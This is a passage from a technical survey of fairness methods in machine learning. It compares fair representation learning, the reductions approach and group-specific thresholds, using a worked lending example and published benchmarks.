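Lechner and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. If Z permits perfect predictions for both tasks, a malicious user can use the classifier for one task on the other. Z therefore guarantees fairness only if each classifier satisfies equalized odds on the other's task.

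A short calculation shows when this is possible. Let a be the share of a group who repay and b the share who make a claim. If claims satisfy equalized odds as a predictor of repayment, both groups have the same claim rate t among people who repay and u among people who default, so

b = u + (t − u) × a

If repayment also satisfies equalized odds as a predictor of claims, there are rates t′ and u′ for which

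a = u′ + (t′ − u′) × b

Each equation describes a straight line, and each group's values of a and b must give a point on both lines. Two different lines cross at most once, so the groups must have the same repayment rate and the same claim rate. If either rate differs, a single representation can't both permit perfect predictions for the two tasks and guarantee equalized odds for them.

The lines coincide only if the two tasks are the same or exact opposites. The paper's proof misses the second case, but that case is harmless. For example, a representation that contains only who will repay also contains who will default, and it satisfies equalized odds for both predictions.

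The more important exception is imperfect accuracy. Few real datasets permit perfect predictions, and the theorem does not limit how well a less accurate representation could serve two tasks. Lechner and colleagues leave this question for future research, and Smola and Smola still describe choosing features for a family of tasks as an open problem.

Another criterion, predictive parity, requires that approved people in both groups repay equally often. No representation can guarantee this when base rates differ, even for a single task, because a malicious user can always approve everyone. The repayment rate among approved people in each group is then that group's base rate.

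Z can also be less useful for a new task while remaining fair. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) observe in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that many recent papers evaluate an encoder on the same task that guided its training. This favors encoders that keep only the features relevant to that task. A credit bureau that chose an encoder for its results in predicting loan repayment could sell data that is useless to an insurer.

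In *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2019) obtained a more positive result by training one representation on several related tasks at once. They proved bounds on how well its accuracy and demographic parity carry over to new tasks. This is compatible with the impossibility results of Lechner and colleagues, because those allow arbitrary changes, while this method relies on similarities between tasks.

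### How far populations move

Lechner and colleagues accept that a producer can achieve demographic parity if it knows the population its users will make decisions about. They doubt that producers usually know this, since applicants differ between universities, courses and years, and between bank branches and loan sizes. But their proof uses a worst-case population, so a producer needs to know how far its users' populations are likely to differ from its own.

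Let M_A and M_B be the total variation distances between the old and new distributions of Z within each group. Then for every classifier

gap in the new population ≤ T + M_A + M_B

This follows from the same argument about distances as Zhao and Gordon's theorem. At the branch with many recent graduates, T and M_A are zero and M_B is 0.33, so the gap of 0.33 is the largest possible. A certificate of 0.28 becomes a limit of 0.38 if each group moves by 0.05. A coarser representation is often more stable, because changes in X that leave Z the same do not affect the limit.

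To measure M_A and M_B in the new population, the producer needs to know people's groups, not just the overall distribution of Z. If home ownership rises from 60% to 70% in group A and falls from 60% to 50% in an equally large group B, the overall rate stays at 60%, but a gap of 0.20 opens between the groups.

The producer can also prepare for changes in where applicants come from. Suppose it compares group A in each of the 50 American states with group B in every state, and finds that the distance is at most 0.10 in all 2,500 comparisons. Every classifier's gap is then at most 0.10 for any mixture of states, even if the two groups come from different states. This is much harder for the encoder, because it has to make group A in a rich state look like group B in a poor one. The bound does not cover changes within a state over time.

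Nearly all the experiments on representations in earlier sections used training and test records from the same dataset, so they do not measure the effect of a new population. Ding and colleagues used their census data to train classifiers in one state and test them in another, and found the results generally unpredictable. This is a reason to test separately on each new population, but they measured the gaps of particular classifiers, not the largest gap that a representation permits. Most of Barrett and colleagues' attackers failed on texts from other sources, which suggests that the gap can also shrink.

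Cleaning can make a classifier more accurate after the population changes, though it can't improve the best achievable accuracy while the population stays the same. Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of an equally large group B repaid their loans during a recession that mainly hit group B's industry. A lender that knows only people's groups approves group A, refuses group B and is right about 75% of people. A lender that can't tell the groups apart approves everyone and is right about 55%. If 60% of both groups repay after the recession and the lenders keep their old rules, the first is right about only 50% of people and the second about 60%.

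The value of removing S therefore depends on why S and Y were related in the training data, and whether that cause persists. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used causal reasoning to distinguish sources of bias in datasets, and found that fair representation methods rely on important assumptions about those sources that researchers rarely state. In the lending example, the producer can't tell from the recession records whether the difference between the groups will last.

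## Pre-processing compared with fairness in training and correction of outputs

Cleaning data reduces accuracy, as do the other ways of enforcing group fairness. A lender that trains its own model can instead add a fairness constraint to the training or correct the finished model's decisions. Each of these two approaches has one strong, well-studied method, and the same 300 loan applicants can illustrate both.

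| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | 20 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 |

If the lender knows these chances exactly, its most accurate rule is to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. This rule approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a gap of 0.20. On average it makes 66 errors, approving 46 applicants who default and refusing 20 who would have repaid.

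### Fairness as a series of weighted learning problems

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to meet a fairness constraint with any learning algorithm that accepts weights on training examples, by training the algorithm many times and changing the weights each time.

Suppose the lender wants a gap of at most 0.15 and will not use S in its decisions. The method adds f to the loss for each approval in group A and subtracts 2f for each approval in group B. Group A is twice as large, so these adjustments cancel out if the lender approves everyone. An ordinary error adds 1 to the loss. With f = 0.4, the losses are as follows.

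| Past borrowers | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Label and weight for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.4 | 1 | Approve, 0.6 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.4 | 0 | Refuse, 1.4 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.8 | 1 | Approve, 1.8 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.2 | 0 | Refuse, 0.2 |

The label in the last column is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. If f rises above 0.5, approving a defaulter in group B has a lower cost than refusing one, so that label changes to "approve". The method thus combines ideas from reweighing and massaging, but those methods only balance the training labels, while this one keeps adjusting until the classifier's decisions meet the limit.

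Training then runs like this:

1. The fine starts at zero. The algorithm finds the rule with the lowest total cost, which approves chances of 60% and above. The gap is 0.20.
2. The gap exceeds the limit, so the method raises the fine.
3. Once the fine passes 0.4, approving the 40 people with a 40% chance becomes cheaper than refusing them. The new rule approves 90% of group A and 80% of group B, a gap of 0.10.
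4. The gap is now below the limit, so the fine falls and the algorithm returns to the earlier rule.
5. The method stops when no other classifier would lower the average cost by much and no other fine would raise it by much.

The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained rules at random for each applicant. Here it uses each rule half the time, so people with a 40% chance have an even chance of getting a loan. The gap is 0.15 and the average number of errors is 70.

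For equalized odds, the method sets separate penalties for people who repaid and people who defaulted. It can handle any criterion that compares average decisions among people who can be identified without knowing the classifier's decision. It cannot handle predictive parity, which compares only people the classifier has approved.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved how close the resulting classifier comes to the best possible one. Let B be a cap on the size of the penalties and ν the tolerance for stopping. Apart from sampling error, the classifier's error rate is at most 2ν above the lowest that the constraint permits, and the difference between any group's approval rate and the overall rate exceeds its limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. These worst-case guarantees are loose. With B = 10 and ν = 0.05, the excess could be 0.11, and the upper bound on training with two groups is about a million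 rounds. The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds the rule with the lowest combined error and penalty in every round, which practical algorithms only approximate.

A lender that dislikes lotteries can try a range of fines and keep the single best rule. In this example, it would have to choose between gaps of 0.10 and 0.20. The search also becomes impractical with more groups. With four groups, the lender would have to vary three fines at once for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

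### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust how its scores become decisions. The lender can achieve demographic parity by approving people in group A whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 60% and people in group B whose predicted chance is at least 40%. Both groups then have an approval rate of 80%, and the lender makes 70 errors.

The reductions method also made 70 errors, but it left a gap of 0.15. The difference arises because the separate thresholds use S at the time of the decision. Without S, the lender would make 102 errors to reach exact parity, because it would have to turn away a quarter of its best applicants, most of whom are in group A. The drawback of separate thresholds is that an applicant with a 40% chance gets a loan in group B but is refused in group A.

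Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both the false positive rate and the true positive rate must match across groups. Each threshold gives a group one pair of these rates, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives the group's ROC curve. The lender can also choose at random between thresholds to reach points below the curve, down to the line that represents guessing. Equalized odds requires a point that every group can reach, so at any given false positive rate, the group with the least informative scores limits the true positive rate for all groups.

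In the first lending example, the classifier had a true positive rate of 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and false positive rates of 0.40 and 0.20. If the lender has only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions to work from, the best correction is to refuse a random one in six of the people it approved in group A and approve a random one in six of those it refused in group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.33. Total errors rise from 63 to 84, with more errors in each group. Equal opportunity is easier to achieve, and with finely graded scores it needs no randomness.

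Hardt and colleagues measured these costs on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. They assumed that a lender makes money by lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

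These figures apply to a lender for which a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as a missed good one. They are shares of profit and cannot be converted into accuracy.

### When group thresholds are optimal

Researchers often call this kind of post-processing optimal. Cerrato and colleagues do so on the condition that S is available at decision time. Hardt and colleagues' theorem also requires the score to equal each person's true probability of a positive outcome given all their features and S. When both conditions hold, no classifier that meets equalized odds has a lower expected loss than the best one that uses only the score and S.

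The proof starts with any classifier that meets the criterion and constructs a new rule from it. For each applicant, the new rule picks a random person with the same score and group and applies the original classifier to that person's features. People with the same score and group have the same chance of repaying, so every group's approval and error rates stay the same on average. The new rule therefore performs exactly as well as the original, even though it depends only on score and group. The argument works for any criterion that depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions, including demographic parity.

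Real scores only approximate the true chances. Hardt and colleagues therefore compared the share of people above each threshold under the real score and under the perfect one, separately for each combination of group and outcome. If the largest difference is d, the best equalized odds rule based on the real score has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the optimum. With d = 0.01 and losses between 0 and 1, the excess is at most about 0.028.

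There is no such assurance when the model is weak. The lender can then choose thresholds that make the best use of a poor score, but a method that changes the training might produce a better score. The theorem also applies to the population from which the lender estimated its rates, so new applicants may need new thresholds.

### The three stages side by side

| Question | Cleaned representation | Reductions method | Group thresholds |
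|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate? | The producer, and users must have no other data | Whoever trains the model | Whoever makes the decisions |
| Is S needed in training? | Yes, by the producer | Yes | Yes, to set the thresholds |
| Is S needed for new people? | By some encoders | No | Yes |
| Which criteria can it meet? | Mainly demographic parity; equalized odds for one task | Parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | The same |
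| Does one effort serve many tasks? | Yes | No | No, but each new effort is small |
| What stops a malicious user? | The limit on every classifier's gap | Nothing | Nothing |
| Can people understand the decisions? | Rarely with neural encoders; more easily with a few cells | Depends on the model; a lottery complicates it | Easy to state, harder to justify |
| How much accuracy does it cost? | Usually the most | Little in most tests | Least, if the score is good |

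Adjusting thresholds requires the least cooperation, because the lender needs only a table of scores, groups and outcomes. It can therefore correct a model that it bought and cannot retrain. But the lender can drop this correction at any time, just as it can drop a fairness constraint in training. Of the three methods, only a cleaned representation still restricts a user who no longer cares about fairness.

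The reductions method does not use S at decision time, which reduces the legal risk of treating two applicants differently when they differ only in S. However, the classifier can still use proxies for S. If the data includes postcodes, favouring the district where most of group B lives may be the way to raise the group's approval rate with the least loss of accuracy. A well-cleaned representation prevents this because none of its features is a proxy for S.

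The choice of fairness criterion also matters within a stage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, sort the penalties added during training into those that match predictions across groups, those that match the network's internal representations across groups, and those that reduce the dependence between predictions and S. They argue that a penalty based on one criterion may do little to satisfy the others. The second kind of penalty is close to fair representation learning, and the network serves as a pre-processing tool if its internal features are released for other tasks. However, features trained to make one prediction fair may do little to make another fair, as the experiment on ten insurance tasks showed.

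Thresholds are easier to maintain than a learned representation. When the population changes, the lender can recompute the thresholds from recent outcomes. A data producer has to retrain its encoder and send new data to every user, who must then train a new classifier.

Cerrato and colleagues consider it a serious weakness of neural encoders that they make decisions hard to explain, because people usually need to understand the decisions that raise fairness concerns. An applicant can understand that the cutoff was 60% for one group and 40% for another, but a bank that received 50 unlabelled numbers from a credit bureau can't say which ones led to a refusal, let alone what the applicant should change.

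### What happens when the methods compete

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first broad comparisons. It covered Feldman and colleagues' repair, three in-training methods and four ordinary classifiers. The five datasets were Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS and the firefighters' exam from *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Each method ran on ten random splits, with two thirds of the records used for training and the rest for testing.

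No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and each method's fairness varied widely from one train-test split to the next. On Adult, with sex as S, one in-training method seemed to offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but its ratio of approval rates varied so much that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to recommend it. Small choices in preparing the data also affected the results. For example, one type of classifier was more accurate on repaired data when race had two categories instead of several.

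Chance explains part of this, since a third of the firefighters' data covers only 39 people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* audited small subgroups in COMPAS over 20 random splits. For one subgroup, a test with a fixed threshold reported a violation in about half the splits, while intervals that accounted for the subgroup's size gave the same result in every split.

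*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) found that each group's error rates differed radically between individual models trained on the same task. When the predictions of many models were averaged, the difference in false positive rates between groups on COMPAS was only 1.8 to 3 percentage points, far below what much of the literature reports. Comparing only a few single models may therefore make a fairness method appear to remove a gap that was mostly noise.

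Agarwal and colleagues compared methods from all three stages on Adult, COMPAS, a study of American law students and a Dutch census. They tested their in-training method, the reductions method, against reweighing, massaging and group thresholds for demographic parity, and against thresholds alone for equalized odds. The reductions method matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing was efficient but often left a substantial gap between groups. Thresholds removed the gap almost entirely, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did at a similar gap. Every method could use S as a feature, so the experiment did not test the main advantage of the reductions method, which is that it does not need S at decision time.

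### Seven years of methods against one baseline

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to threshold adjustment in two ways. Researchers required it to equalise the groups' error rates exactly, while other methods could leave a small gap and keep more accuracy. The methods also started from different models, so a fairness method could look better only because its starting model was better.

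To solve the first problem, Cruz and Hardt computed the best thresholds for any permitted gap. To solve the second, they used "unprocessing", which gives a fairness-constrained model the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, whatever the gap. Suppose an ordinary model is 81% accurate with an equalized odds gap of 0.30, and a constrained model is 78% accurate with a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 79%, its scores are less useful than the ordinary model's, so correcting the ordinary model to a gap of 0.05 should give more than 78% accuracy.

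They trained four types of model, alone and in combination with five fairness methods: LFR, the CorrelationRemover, two versions of the reductions method, and FairGBM, which adds constraints to boosted decision trees. They trained each of the 20 resulting combinations with 50 random settings, giving 1,000 models per dataset. The main experiments used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records and four racial groups. They trained 11,000 models in total, including those for additional tests with two groups and with medical data.

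On each task, they selected the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, without regard to fairness, and then corrected it with thresholds. This model matched or beat all the others at every level of the equalized odds gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The selected model always used boosted trees. It had been trained on the CorrelationRemover's output on two tasks and with the reductions method on one, so fairness methods sometimes produced the best scores, although correcting those scores with thresholds gave the best results.

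The two pre-processing methods did poorly. LFR could reach a small gap between groups only with a large loss of accuracy, and none of its models came near the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. The reductions method and FairGBM did best among the competing methods, though the main version of the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

This is strong evidence for thresholds in the setting Cruz and Hardt studied. They point out that they tested only tabular data, not images or text, and that theorists have constructed cases in which post-processing is far from optimal. The choice of criterion also put pre-processing at a disadvantage. LFR and the CorrelationRemover try to remove the link between the data and S, which leads towards demographic parity, but Cruz and Hardt scored methods on equalized odds. When base rates differ, a method that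 achieves demographic parity will usually score poorly on equalized odds. The comparison also included no neural encoder and no method with a certificate.

### Newer benchmarks

Later benchmarks have mostly examined a single stage or the quality of the comparisons. *FFB* (2023) covers in-training methods and warns that small differences in preparing and splitting the data have made published results hard to compare. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) notes that researchers often choose datasets for convenience or popularity, so practitioners still have little guidance on which data suits which method.

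With logistic regression on Adult, Oldfield and colleagues found that reweighing brought most fairness measures closer to zero across thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, at similar balanced accuracy. They also report that Feldman and colleagues' repair had almost no effect on fairness, but they base this on figures that describe only the training labels. The repair doesn't change those labels, so the figures could not have shown an effect.

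*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tests whether a fairness method still works when the data changes. It builds a causal graph from the training data, then searches equivalent graphs for a plausible change that would make the method fail. This test suits a data producer better than more random splits, because the producer's users often serve different populations.

### The case that the contests leave out

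Defenders of pre-processing can reply that these comparisons assume one trusted party with one task. Gupta and colleagues note that pre-processing has to make every classifier fair, while methods for the other two stages have to do so for only one. They consider pre-processing most useful when a third party is responsible for fairness and the user may not care about it. Cerrato and colleagues call this separation of roles the only advantage still unique to fair representations.

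The reply is correct that none of the contests scored a method by the largest gap a user could create. In the example with 300 applicants, a lender that holds the original data can approve only people with a 90% chance of repaying, which produces a gap of 0.40. Neither of the other two methods prevents this, and a contest that counted it would rank both last.

However, the rival methods can work in the separated setting if the producer applies them. A credit bureau that holds S could compute the group thresholds and send the lender only a recommendation for each applicant, "approve" or "refuse". A recommendation is a representation with two values, so the gap of any rule based on it is at most the gap between the groups' rates of "approve" recommendations. In the example, both rates are 80%, so the lender could not use this data to discriminate between the groups. If it followed the recommendations,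 it would make only 70 errors.

For a single known task, a bureau can protect against a malicious user without a learned encoder. It can also serve several lenders by giving each its own recommendations, as long as they do not pool them. Learned representations have an advantage only when the bureau does not know what its customers will predict, when customers refuse to share their outcomes, or when one customer needs the data for many tasks. In the last case, separate recommendations for each task could together reveal S, as the two coin-toss representations did earlier.

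Pre-processing protects against unfair classifiers only if the representation hides the sensitive attribute S, and automated searches for S showed that many representations do not. Gupta and colleagues found that classifiers trained on some adversarial representations had larger parity gaps than a network trained on the original data with no fairness constraint. Releasing such data would make classifiers less accurate and harder to explain without protecting against unfairness. Methods that certify a limit on unfairness avoid this problem, but their guarantees can be weak on new tasks, as FARE's were.

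### Which stage suits which situation

A lender that wants to be fair should start by training the most accurate model it can and then setting a threshold for each group, provided it has only one task and may lawfully use S for each applicant. The evidence is strongest for equalized odds on large tabular datasets. Setting group thresholds also suits an organisation that has bought a model it can't change.

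If the lender may use S to develop its model but not to decide on applicants, the reductions method or another constraint in training is the better choice. It will usually reduce accuracy more than thresholds would, by an amount that depends on how well the other features separate the groups. The lender should also check whether it can justify randomized decisions to the applicants it rejects.

Cleaned data is the better choice for a producer that supplies several users or tasks it cannot supervise, if demographic parity is the right goal and the users have no other data about the same people. The producer should prefer an encoder that outputs few distinct values or adds noise, test it with strong attackers and publish a certificate. If the producer knows the task and has outcome data, it should compare using the encoder with releasing fair recommendations instead.

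An untrusted bank that already has its applicants' full records fits none of these situations. It can ignore the cleaned data, leave out the constraint or change the thresholds, so a regulator has to examine the decisions themselves.
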